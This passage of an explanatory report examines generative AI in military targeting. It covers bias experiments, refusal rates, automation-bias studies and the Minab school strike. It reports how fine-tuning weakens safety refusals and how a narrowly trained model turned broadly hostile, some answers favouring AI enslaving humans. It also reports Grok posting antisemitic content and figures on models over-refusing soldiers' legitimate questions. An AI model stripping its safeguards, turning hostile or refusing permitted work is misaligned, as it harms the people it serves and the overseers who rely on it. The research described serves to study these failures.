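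All seven models treated countries in conflict or tension 0.5 to 2.1 points less evenly than fictional or uncontested ones. Rewording a prompt also changed the answers, so Abboud and colleagues measured that effect separately. Beyond that effect, swapping the countries added 1.24 points for countries in conflict or tension and 0.57 for the rest. The average scores were highest for China and Taiwan, Russia and Ukraine, Israel and Palestine, and Iran and Israel. Hiding the country names from the judge made little difference, so the judge's own bias probably didn't produce the result.

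The same unevenness could affect a legal summary in a target file. If a model describes one country's convoy as "humanitarian" and another's as "dual-use" on the same evidence, a military lawyer would begin reviewing each with a different description. The scores do not show that this has happened, and Drinkall found no significant regional difference in strikes on civilian targets, though with few runs per region.

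### The language of the question

For *How user language affects conflict fatality estimates in ChatGPT*, Steinert and Kazenwadel (2025) randomly picked 50 Israeli air strikes in Gaza and 50 Turkish air strikes on Kurdish targets from a conflict database. They asked GPT-3.5 how many people each strike had killed, 50 times in each side's language. The estimates were 34 per cent lower in Hebrew than in Arabic, and 33 per cent lower in Turkish than in Kurdish, with a margin of about 12 points either way. The model was also more likely to deny that the strike had happened, or to describe a different event, when asked in the attacker's language. Some Turkish answers instead described Kurdish militants killing 13 Turks in a cave.

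GPT-3.5's estimates in Arabic, the higher of the two sets, were well above Arabic newspapers' own counts for the Gaza strikes those newspapers had covered. Steinert and Kazenwadel think the model confused obscure strikes with famous, deadlier ones, which Arabic sources covered more. Averaging the estimates from the two languages would therefore not have fixed the problem.

GPT-3.5 is obsolete, but a small repeat with GPT-4 found an effect in the same direction. In other tasks, some models from 2026 still behave differently depending on the language used. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) ran the same crises in four languages. In the crisis labelled "balanced", Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched nuclear weapons in 93 per cent of runs in English but 17 per cent in Japanese. In the crisis where its side was dominant, Gemini Pro 3.1 launched in 53 per cent of runs in English,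 13 per cent in Japanese and 100 per cent in French. GPT-5.2 was consistent across languages but no safer, launching in at least 93 per cent of runs in each.

The language a model works in can change its tone without changing its decision. In *The Shibboleth Effect* (2026), Llama 4 Maverick played a stand-in for Greece in a simulated dispute. Its rhetoric was more coercive in Turkish than in English, but its willingness to compromise did not clearly change. Language can also reduce local detail. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) found that models gave identical answers for all 14 Arabic-speaking countries to 66.5 per cent of questions in Arabic, compared with 46.5 per cent in English. Such answers lack the detail an analyst needs to judge whether armed men at a gathering are normal in one part of Iraq.

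### A place name and a satellite image

The test with material most like that in a target file comes from disaster relief. In *Naming places makes AI models fabricate disaster damage*, Chen, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested 27 models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They showed the models images of the same areas before and after 43 disasters and asked whether each image showed damaged buildings. They kept the image and the question the same and changed only one sentence, which named a place without mentioning a disaster.

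| Sentence before the question | Damage reported where all buildings were intact | Damage reported where buildings were damaged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4% | 68.5% |
| The place in the image | 12.6% | 72.7% |
| A place with no well-known disaster | 2.5% | 54.5% |

Naming the port of Beirut, where an explosion killed more than 200 people in 2020, raised the rate of false reports of damage there by 25.9 percentage points. Adding the date of the disaster to the place name raised the average rate of false reports to 21.6 per cent. Giving the models a "before" picture for comparison tripled the effect of the place name, although it should have helped.

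Chen and colleagues also showed the models 204 images of undamaged residential areas in 34 countries without saying where they were taken. In separate requests, they asked the models to guess the location and to look for damage. For images from countries without a recent major conflict, open-weight models (those that anyone can download) wrongly reported damage in 19.3 per cent of cases when they guessed a conflict-affected country, usually Ukraine, and in 6.9 per cent otherwise.

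The place name's effect was stronger for disasters that a model had learned more about, and it grew by 11 points for each tenfold increase in model size. In ten open-weight models, the information from the image remained intact, but the place name pushed the answer towards "damaged" at a later stage of processing, so better cameras would not solve the problem.

Checking a model's confidence and comparing several models, two common precautions in targeting, would also have caught little. The models gave their false reports a median confidence of 85 out of 100, close to the 90 for correct ones. A majority vote of all 27 models, with both place and date in the prompt, still left an effect of 12.3 points, because the models shared the same associations. Agreement between two models is therefore weak support for a positive identification.

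Armed forces face a similar task when they assess the damage from a strike. A model that reports damage where there is none may persuade planners that they have already destroyed a target. If it misses real damage, they may order a second strike, which could hit rescuers. Extending the findings from damage to hostility is more speculative. A model that associates a town with an insurgency might mistake an ordinary compound there for a base, by much the same mechanism, but Chen and colleagues did not test this.

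One safeguard, an instruction to rely only on the image, reduced the effect from 14.5 points to 3.3 when the prompt included the place and date, but the models then detected 21.3 points less of the real damage. Another safeguard, telling the models the true share of damaged buildings, still left an effect of 6.6 points. Specialised training didn't reliably help either. GeoChat, a model fine-tuned for satellite images, showed six times the effect of the general model it was built on. A military that removes a supplier's safeguards and trains its own specialist model should not expect this to remove the bias.

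### The same model with more and fewer safeguards

Testing the critics' second link requires comparing versions of one model, and the results depend on which safeguard is missing. The base model in Rivera and colleagues' wargame, GPT-4-Base, escalated more than the trained models, but it also had not been trained to follow instructions. An earlier paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI, 2022), measured bias itself, comparing GPT-3 with versions trained on human ratings. When the prompt asked for respectful language, the trained versions produced about a quarter fewer toxic outputs, but they did no better than GPT-3 on two standard tests of social bias.

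Further training can weaken a model's safeguards by accident. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, gave GPT-3.5 extra training on ordinary, harmless examples. It then complied with almost one in three harmful requests, up from about one in 20. A military that trains a commercial model further on its own manuals may therefore lose the safeguards that the supplier tested.

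Training a model to do one harmful task can make it behave badly on unrelated ones. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o to write code with undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave hostile or deceptive answers to unrelated questions about 20 per cent of the time, and some of these favoured AI enslaving humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. The behaviour did not appear when users in the training examples asked for the flawed code for a class. The model had apparently learned something about what kind of assistant it was, as well as how to write flawed code.

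Later experiments repeated the result with other models and subjects. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), narrow training on risky financial data raised the share of misaligned answers from Llama 3.3 70B from zero to 40.7 per cent and made the model less honest. Attempts to push it back towards honesty made it more honest, but more than 20 per cent of its answers were still misaligned. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that misalignment varies between questions, so a short test could miss it. Signals inside the original model could help predict which answers would become misaligned, which might one day help testers choose questions.

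The Pentagon has not announced any plan to train models on bad code or reckless advice. Betley and colleagues also compared their model with a version of GPT-4o that had weakened refusals. That version accepted harmful requests far more often, but it rarely gave hostile answers to ordinary questions. Losing refusals is therefore a different failure from becoming broadly misaligned, and evidence of either one does not necessarily show the other.

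The most relevant comparison comes from EdgeRunner AI, which makes models for soldiers. In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) tested two versions of the company's 20-billion-parameter model on 221 questions written by US Army veterans. The original answered 3 per cent, and a version with its refusals suppressed answered 69.5 per cent. Suppressing refusals lowered scores on other military tasks by 2 per cent on average, which counts against the idea that fewer refusals must make a model worse in general. But the company did not report whether the altered model had the harms critics expect, which are more bias, overlooking civilians more often and helping with unlawful requests.

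### Grok in July 2025

In early July 2025, xAI changed the instructions for the version of Grok that replies to users on the social network X. xAI told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, and to assume that subjective views in the media were biased. On 8 July, Grok posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted posts and removed the instruction about politically incorrect claims.

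Four days later xAI apologised for "horrific behavior" and blamed a change to code between X and the language model. It said the change had been active for 16 hours and had left Grok open to copying users' posts, including extremist ones. The instructions it identified included one not to fear offending people who are politically correct and another to reflect the tone of the post. xAI removed the code and said the underlying model was not at fault.

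Critics can fairly cite this as a case of looser instructions making a model worse within days. It was not a controlled experiment, because xAI had both allowed the chatbot to offend and ordered it to imitate, and strangers on the internet were trying to provoke it. A planning tool on a closed network would face fewer users like that. How the chatbot failed still matters to a military buyer, because tests of the language model alone would have missed the problem.

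On 14 July, six days after the posts, the Pentagon announced agreements worth up to $200 million each with xAI, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. In December it said it would put xAI's models on GenAI.mil and that users would also get real-time insights from X, whose posts Grok had imitated in July. Hegseth confirmed the plan in his January announcement about Grok.

### Safety training that hides or adds bias

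Defenders of the Pentagon's policy can point out that safety training has biases of its own. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, gave older models the same statements in African American English and in standard American English. Training on human ratings had removed the models' open prejudice but not their hidden prejudice. These models described Black Americans positively when asked about them directly, but associated speakers of the dialect with strongly negative traits when given only text written in it. In hypothetical murder trials, the models chose the death penalty for 27.7 per cent of African American English speakers and 22.8 per cent of standard American English speakers.

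In targeting, hidden bias may be more dangerous than overt bias. An officer would notice a file that insulted an ethnic group, but probably not one that rated an intercepted message as more suspicious because of the speaker's rural dialect. A buyer who checks only for offensive language would pass both a fair model and a biased one that avoids such language.

Training on human ratings can also introduce a political slant. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) found that such training had moved OpenAI's models towards the opinions of liberal, educated and wealthier Americans. In the best-known case of factual distortion, in February 2024, Google's Gemini produced pictures of Black and Asian soldiers in 1943 German uniforms. Google suspended Gemini's ability to generate images of people. It said that it had tuned the model to show a range of people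 but had failed to allow for cases where a range was plainly wrong.

The slant need not be American. In 22.3 per cent of Abboud and colleagues' pairs involving conflict or tension, the Chinese model Qwen3.5-122B rejected the premise of a scenario for only one of the two countries. Its unevenness score fell from 4.96 to 3.27 when the researchers left out pairs with a refusal or a rejected premise. Both Qwen3.5 models were also particularly uneven in scenarios involving China. Abboud and colleagues suggest that training data or model-specific safeguards may explain such differences between country pairs.

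### How often models refuse military questions

FitzGerald and colleagues measured refusals for 31 general-purpose models as well as their own. The veterans wrote realistic questions that soldiers might commonly ask but that a model was likely to treat as unsafe. The table shows some of the results. Where the figures do not add up to 100, the rest are responses in which the model evaded the question, returned a blank or lacked the information.

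| Model | Answered | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.7% | 25.8% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 58.1% | 41.6% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46.6% | 33.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42.4% | 54.6% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 39.2% | 45.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 16.6% | 83.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.2% | 95.2% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 1.8% | 98.2% |

These rates support the complaint that commercial safeguards hinder soldiers. A medic or a bomb-disposal team can't use a tool that turns down nearly every question about explosives. But the veterans chose questions that models were likely to refuse, and EdgeRunner sells the alternative, so the figures do not show how often models refuse military requests in general. In *ARMOR 2025*, the model that refused most often, Qwen 3 Next 80B, turned down only 1.7 per cent of the questions on military law and ethics. The few refusals tended to concern high-stakes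 matters, such as when soldiers may engage or how they should treat detainees, where a refusal could leave a soldier without the legal rule.

Grok 4.1 Fast refused twice as often when it was set to reason before answering. Depending on this setting, buyers who choose a supplier for its permissive reputation may get a model that behaves differently from what they expected.

FitzGerald and colleagues want closed military models that never refuse a request. Their benchmark counts refusals of legitimate questions, so a perfect score would not show whether a model still refuses to plan an attack on a hospital. Checking that would require a second test made up of requests for unlawful acts.

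### Is bias reduction "ideological tuning"?

Bias reduction trains a model to change its answers, and some of it would fall under the ban on ideological tuning in Hegseth's January memo. Gemini's images of soldiers were false, and a planner is better off without a model that alters facts to make them more agreeable. Other bias reduction makes answers more accurate. If a model reports damage in an intact street because it has inferred that the street is in Ukraine, training it to stop makes it more objective, and no political party has a stake in that.

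Where the facts are known, a change to the model is a correction if it makes errors rarer and more evenly spread, whatever the motives of the people who made it. Where no correct answer exists, as in the CSIS scenarios, the buyer has to decide which tendencies to accept. A model with no safeguard training would still have the associations in its training data, so it would not be neutral.

The objectivity benchmarks the memo ordered could use the method of Chen, Abboud and their colleagues, which is to keep the evidence the same, change the place or country, and see whether the answer changes. That would detect hidden bias as well as political slant. A test that covered only American party politics would miss nearly everything that could put a clinic on a target list.

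None of these studies checked whether a biased answer ended up in a real target file, and none measured how much a particular model's bias changed with its safeguards. Part of that gap would be easy to close. EdgeRunner built its model on gpt-oss-20b, one of the seven models that Abboud and colleagues tested, and has versions with and without most of the refusals. Running the same 800 pairs of prompts through both versions would show whether the more compliant one also treats countries less evenly.

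## Experiments on people who review a machine's advice

The third link in the critics' argument holds only if the people who review a model's output would have caught its errors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model proposes 1,000 targets and 50 are wrong. Careful reviewers might stop 40 of those, leaving ten to be struck, while hurried reviewers using the same model might stop only ten, leaving 40.

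Wrong strikes = T × e × (1 − c)

Here T is the number of proposed targets, e is the share of them that are wrong, and c is the share of the wrong ones that reviewers catch.

| | Careful review | Hurried review |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong targets proposed | 50 | 50 |
| Wrong targets stopped | 40 | 10 |
| Wrong targets struck | 10 | 40 |
| Wrong targets as a share of all strikes | 1.0% | 4.0% |

The last row assumes that reviewers approve all 950 sound targets. To get back to ten wrong strikes with hurried reviewers, the supplier would have to cut the model's errors from 50 to about 12, or the command would have to propose 250 targets instead of 1,000. Experiments give some idea of what raises or lowers c, but they can't supply its real value for a targeting cell.

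### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias, or too much trust in a machine's advice, can lead to two kinds of mistake. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice. For example, an officer might approve a strike on a clinic that the file lists as a depot. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert. An officer might skip the check for nearby schools because the software had not flagged any.

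The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is to reject sound advice from a machine, which can also lead to civilian deaths. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. By their account, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this identification and relied on their own mistaken judgement.

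People do not necessarily check a model's advice better when the model improves. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review of the research by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with software that was always highly accurate than with software whose accuracy varied. In the invented example, if the supplier halved the model's errors to 25 but reviewers relaxed and caught 60 per cent of them instead of 80, ten wrong targets would still reach a strike.

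### Friendly or enemy aircraft

For the largest experiment on a military task, Horowitz and Kahn (2023, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*) surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants judged from a picture whether an aircraft was friendly or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten more in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had 7 or 10 seconds to decide.

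In most rounds, participants gave an answer and then received advice, which they could follow or ignore. The advice came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The instructions described the adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right.

People who knew least about AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20 per cent of the time. The rate rose to 25 per cent among people with a modest background in AI and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn argue that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology, while people who know more understand its limits. Participants who got every practice round right switched 18 per cent of the time after AI advice, compared with over 25 per cent for those who got none right.

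In harder rounds, the rate at which people switched their answers after AI advice was about 3.5 percentage points higher. Critics of hurried targeting would expect this increase, but the harder rounds combined a time limit with a more obscured picture, so the experiment can't show how much of it came from haste.

Switching can also be the right choice, as when a person drops a wrong answer after good advice. Participants got an average of 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, close to the 2.5 expected from guessing, and someone who is guessing loses little by taking advice. The study is therefore better evidence about who relies on AI than about how well a competent reviewer catches its errors.

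### Cadets at West Point

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets training to become army officers at the United States Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. For the main comparison, they used only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture.

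| | Cadets | Comparable public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of doing so when the AI advice was wrong (95% interval) | 8.3% (4.4 to 12.1) | 18.2% (15.0 to 21.3) |
| Did not switch although the AI advice was right, as a share of the same rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |
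| Changed answer when told the adviser was extensively tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Changed answer when told the adviser was still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |

The third row is the most useful for the critics' argument because it shows how reviewers responded when the machine was wrong. Cadets were less than half as likely as the public to follow wrong advice, even after adjustment for practice scores, age, sex and background in AI. This is encouraging for anyone who relies on trained officers to check a machine.

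Kahn and colleagues use the fourth row to measure algorithm aversion and conclude that both groups rejected good advice more often than they accepted bad advice. The measure probably overstates distrust. The advice was right in about half of the cadets' 516 rounds, or about 258, and Kahn and colleagues count 229 of these as rejections. Cadets who scored 77 per cent in practice are unlikely to have started with a wrong answer in nearly nine of every ten such rounds. Many must already have been right and had no reason to change their answer.

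Training may not explain the cadets' better results. They were much better at the task to begin with, and they were volunteers. They also took part in 2025, whereas the public answered in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove that training made the difference. If it did, a military that cuts such training should expect its reviewers to catch fewer errors, though the experiment did not test the effect of cutting it.

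Cadets also paid more attention than the public to whether the adviser was described as tested. This is sensible in real life, but in the experiment the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right. An officer in a headquarters has to trust whoever wrote the description. If the testing office has lost its staff, a label such as "extensively tested" could mislead officers who take testing seriously.

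### When the advice comes with an argument

An aircraft identification is a single word, but a generative model can supply several paragraphs of reasons, which may persuade a reader to stop looking for others. *Thinking—fast, slow, and artificial*, a 2026 paper by Shaw and Nave, calls one result "cognitive surrender". *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), a study of students using generative AI for maths problems, explains the term as adopting an AI's output as one's own answer with minimal scrutiny. An officer would do this by accepting a model's conclusion that a target is a depot without asking what supports it. In cognitive offloading, a person hands over only a narrow task, such as measuring the distance from the target to the nearest school, and keeps control of the reasoning.

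In the maths study, students who used generative AI finished faster but learned less, and the effect depended on their age and on supervision. A targeting cell is supervised more closely than homework, so surrender to the machine's advice may be less common there. But the loss of learning could weaken review in the long run, because officers who have always let a model analyse imagery may lack the skill to notice its mistakes, however much time they have.

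*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that advice also made participants less willing to admit doubt, even when the advice was wrong and they had an incentive to be accurate. The effect could matter legally in targeting, because commanders must presume a building is civilian when in doubt. A lawyer can stop the strike on the clinic by saying "I don't know what this building is now," but may never raise the question if a fluent file removes the doubt without adding evidence.

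Some software makes people stop and think before they accept an answer. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that the most effective designs prompt users to question the output and check it independently. Simplistic or confusing explanations can increase misplaced trust. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) reports an online experiment with 214 people, some of whom had to reflect on the assumptions in an AI-written plan or on "what if" questions about it. A version for targeting might ask what the analyst would expect to see if a targeted depot had become a clinic, and then require a recent photograph. This takes time, so a command that wants 1,000 targets a day would have a reason to switch it off.

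### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to failures in the system's automated tracking and identification, and partly to an established practice of defaulting to its automated settings. People were "in the loop" both times, as Paul Scharre notes in CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026), but the automation was part of the reason they didn't understand what the system was doing.

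After the second shooting, the military effectively took the Patriot offline for the rest of the invasion. Within weeks, its users had gone from trusting the system too much to trusting it too little to use it. The Pentagon has its own reason to want careful review, because a few bad errors can leave it unable to rely on a weapon it needs.

Both the army's habits and the operators' psychology mattered. Kahn and colleagues warn that if the standard procedure is to trust software more than its accuracy warrants, errors will follow even if no individual is biased. Researchers can't detect this problem with a survey that tests people one at a time.

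The Patriot is an imperfect guide to generative models. Its operators had to react to what might be an incoming missile, whereas planners can often wait before they strike a building. Its software also followed fixed rules, so engineers could trace a failure afterwards, which would be much harder if a language model misidentified a clinic as a depot.

### The September hearing and the five-second rule

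On 16 September 2026 the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body in the House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI. Witnesses said that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Authenticating a target means confirming that it matches its description in the file.

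The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment and two other research institutions. None represented the Pentagon. The documents filed with the hearing included +972 Magazine's investigation of Lavender and a New York Times report on a drone guided entirely by AI, with no human reviewer, that killed three Ukrainians.

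Stanley (2026) testified for the Pentagon before the House Armed Services Committee in May that engineers had worked alongside soldiers to build Maven tools that "amplify human judgment", and that the tools had shortened targeting in the Iran campaign. The number of users had quadrupled. Whether each reviewer now has more to check depends on how many of the new users check targets and how many produce proposals.

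Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, argues that supervision turns into rubber-stamping when people have too little time. It wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon attacks. Commanders could waive the rule, and it would not apply to urgent defensive systems.

Five seconds might be enough to stop a drone heading for an ambulance, but not to open a second photograph or telephone an aid agency. Horowitz and Kahn gave their participants longer than that to compare a few features of an aircraft. The proposal covers autonomous weapons, but if Congress applied the same minimum to target files, the 20 seconds that one officer reported spending on each Lavender name would meet it. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of such short reviews were probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected how much confidence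 Israeli commanders required. A useful minimum for target files would specify what the reviewer must look at as well as for how long.

### People also err without AI

The main reply to the critics is that human targeting was never as careful as they suggest. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because planners had the wrong location for a Yugoslav military office and their databases still listed the embassy at an old address. Human reviewers approved that target with no AI speeding up their work, although an opinion piece in the Star-Telegram cites the bombing as proof that databases become outdated and that a slower process catches mistakes.

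Software can also find things that people miss. Votel, a retired general, told Task & Purpose that he favours AI in target selection because it can go through huge amounts of data much faster than people can. ARI wants stricter rules, but it credits Maven's image recognition with improving accuracy and reducing analysts' errors when people decide what to do with the results.

AI with hurried reviewers can have a lower error rate than people alone and still lead to more wrong strikes. Suppose a staff without AI approves 100 strikes and eight hit the wrong target. Its error rate is 8 per cent, twice that of the hurried reviewers in the table, but those reviewers allow 40 wrong strikes. The lower rate is a fair argument for AI if the force would have made roughly the same number of strikes anyway. If the software made the extra strikes possible, the total number of wrong strikes is the better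 measure of harm.

A second program could check the first by comparing every proposed target with recent images and a list of clinics, and flagging any conflict. If it flagged half of the 40 errors that hurried reviewers miss, and staff acted on every flag, wrong strikes would fall from 40 to 20. This would take little work, but the second program would need to use different evidence and have different biases. Staff might also treat the absence of a flag as proof that a target is safe to strike.

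### How trained targeting staff might differ

Trained staff could do better than the participants in these experiments because they know the terrain and the enemy, work in teams, and may have a lawyer in the room who will object. They could also do worse if they are tired, a senior officer is waiting, or the last 200 files were correct. The cadets' survey took a median of 12 minutes, while a targeting shift lasts hours.

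Another difference is that participants in the aircraft experiments had to commit to an answer before they saw the advice, whereas an officer usually opens a file already labelled "depot". People who form their own view first are probably harder to mislead, so the experiments may understate automation bias in targeting. Showing the analyst the photographs before the model's label could therefore be a simple safeguard.

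The advice in the experiments was wrong about half the time, far more often than a military would tolerate. Reviewers who see one error in every 20 files have less reason to stay alert. The aircraft experiments also measured only errors of commission, since participants could correct an answer only if they received advice.

None of these studies varied the number of reviewers or the presence of a lawyer, so the fall from 40 errors caught to ten is still a made-up example. An investigation of a single strike, such as the one on a school in Minab, Iran, can show which checks failed in that strike but not how often they fail. A military could measure that by planting known errors in old target files, having a generative model write the summaries, and giving the files to trained teams. Some teams would have an hour for each file and others a minute, and some in each group would have a lawyer.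 Comparing the number of planted errors each team caught would show how many more errors get through when a command cuts time or staff.

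## A case report: the strike on the Minab school

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US air campaign against Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. More than 150 people died, most of them children. The strike resembles the invented clinic case because an American database still listed the school building as part of a naval base. The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, so most of the evidence about the error comes from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously.

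### The morning of the strike

The Associated Press's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) draws on video, satellite images and interviews, some of them with people in touch with the families. The strike came on a Saturday, a school day in Iran, and hundreds of children were probably in the building. After bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9.40, the staff telephoned parents and asked them to come early. State media announced at 10.15 that all schools were closing. One father heard the explosions ten minutes after collecting his ten-year-old son and offering a lift to two younger relatives, who had said their own father was on his way.

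The school stood in the same walled compound as a base of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Some pupils were children of Guard officers, and others came from local families. Amnesty International found that guided weapons directly hit the school and 12 other structures in the compound, so a stray missile is an unlikely explanation. ProPublica reports that Bellingcat, an open-source research group, authenticated a video of a Tomahawk cruise missile striking next to the school.

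Counts of the dead differ partly because Iran had shut down the internet and kept most foreign journalists out. The best documented count is from Airwars, which spent months matching names to victims. Airwars named 123 children, all aged 13 or younger, and 34 adults, including 26 school staff. The Iranian authorities put the total at 168 in March, according to Amnesty International (2026). The judiciary's news agency reported that at least 110 schoolchildren were killed, though its own breakdown of 66 boys and 54 girls adds up to 120.

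Some higher figures may come from a misreading of that total. CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (Cohen) cites Iranian state media for 168 children and 14 adults killed, which appears to mistake the total number of dead for the number of children. Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) gives about 180 dead.

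| Who gave the figure | Dead | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| Airwars | 157 to 168 | 123 named |
| UN fact-finding mission | 157 | 123 |
| Amnesty International | 156 | More than 120 |
| Iranian authorities, March | 168 | 110 to 120 |
| Iranian state media, as CNN cites it | 182 | 168 |
| Bloomberg Government, May | About 180 | No figure |

### How the school stayed on the target list

The school building was once part of the naval base. A New York Times analysis described in Forecast International's *AI in Iran* (2026) found that a fence separated the two at some point between 2013 and 2016. In an article carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), The Washington Post dated the school's separate entrances to between mid-2015 and early 2016 and found a play area on Google Earth from 2017.

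The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which oversees the military's main database of foreign sites, did not update the entry. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, the Los Angeles Times traced the failure to the database itself, which dates from the 1980s and depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years late, and GAO had pointed out deficiencies in 2020.

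One analyst noticed the change and recorded it in a digital intelligence tool in 2019, but the tool was not connected to the database the military uses to develop targets. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards without correcting the database entry. A US official told the Associated Press that the people developing targets did not know the building was a school.

The New York Times reported that the imagery used for the target was seven years old, but its age can't fully explain the mistake. A satellite image from 2018 already showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter's summary of a Bloomberg investigation. If the reviewers had an image from 2019, they could probably have seen the playground. They may not have looked closely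 at a building already labelled in the database.

Officers at Central Command then created the target coordinates from the DIA's outdated data, according to the New York Times report in the Oman Observer, *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* (2026). Former military leaders told Semafor's Reed Albergotti, in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (2026), that the compound would have been a deliberate target, meaning one that staff select well in advance. It had probably been on a list that the military compiled over decades and its lawyers could review. They said people would also normally recheck such targets in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike.

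There was another chance to stop the strike. Three sources told CNN that senior commanders had bypassed warnings that intelligence on potential targets in Iran was severely out of date. Two of the sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the warnings were built into the platform staff use to develop targets.

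The military also has an optional procedure, target vetting, for checking the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable. Central Command reviewed targets before the war, but it is unclear whether anyone requested vetting for Minab.

### Bloomberg's account of the inquiry

In September 2026 Bloomberg published the most detailed account of the Pentagon's inquiry. People involved in the inquiry blamed stale intelligence, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises what they said about the software. The military's records still labelled the school as a Guard facility, and the Maven Smart System included it among the sites it recommended for attack on the first day. Some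 Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Lists of proposed targets that had taken hours to prepare in earlier wars now took minutes.

No civilian-harm specialist assessed the site before the strike. Bloomberg linked this to the cuts that had left Central Command's team with one person and to decisions that reduced the team's role.

According to Erfan, some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, and it did not. This would be an error of omission, a form of automation bias. The account is hard to reconcile with CNN's report that commanders received alerts, but the two could describe different people or different software. For example, a warning might have reached a senior officer while the analysts below saw a list of targets without it. In that case, the analysts would have trusted the software too much, and the officer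 would have ignored its warning.

Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the data or for finding flaws in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. The first point is reasonable, since Palantir did not write the database entry. But a product that turns old entries into recommendations can make them look more current than they are, so its designers had good reason to show how old the entries were.

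Bloomberg did not report that software ordered or carried out the attack. General David Petraeus, a former head of Central Command, said on 23 October that AI had helped with the targeting but that he believed a person made the final decision. This was his own assessment, not a finding of the inquiry. It agrees with the other accounts but does not establish how much the person who approved the target knew about it.

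The earliest accounts put less blame on AI. Albergotti reported in March that people who gathered intelligence and analysed satellite photographs had made the mistake, and argued that software with access to more information might have avoided it. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company and had no inside knowledge, told Military Times that the missile had almost certainly hit the coordinates it was given, and that the main problem was that the base was so close to the school. Later reports support his first point but not his second, because the school building was itself on the target list.

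These explanations are partly compatible. People created the bad record and failed to correct it, and Maven then helped others act on it quickly. The evidence for the bad record is stronger, because several news organisations reported it and satellite images show when the site changed. The claim that staff relied too much on Maven depends mainly on Bloomberg's unnamed sources.

### Denials, delays and the UN mission

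On 7 March, President Trump said, without giving evidence, that the strike was "done by Iran". Within days, a preliminary American assessment found the United States at fault and the Pentagon opened a formal investigation, as NPR reported on Michigan Public (2026). A White House spokesperson said the investigation was continuing and the United States "does not target civilians", according to WBHM's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school*.

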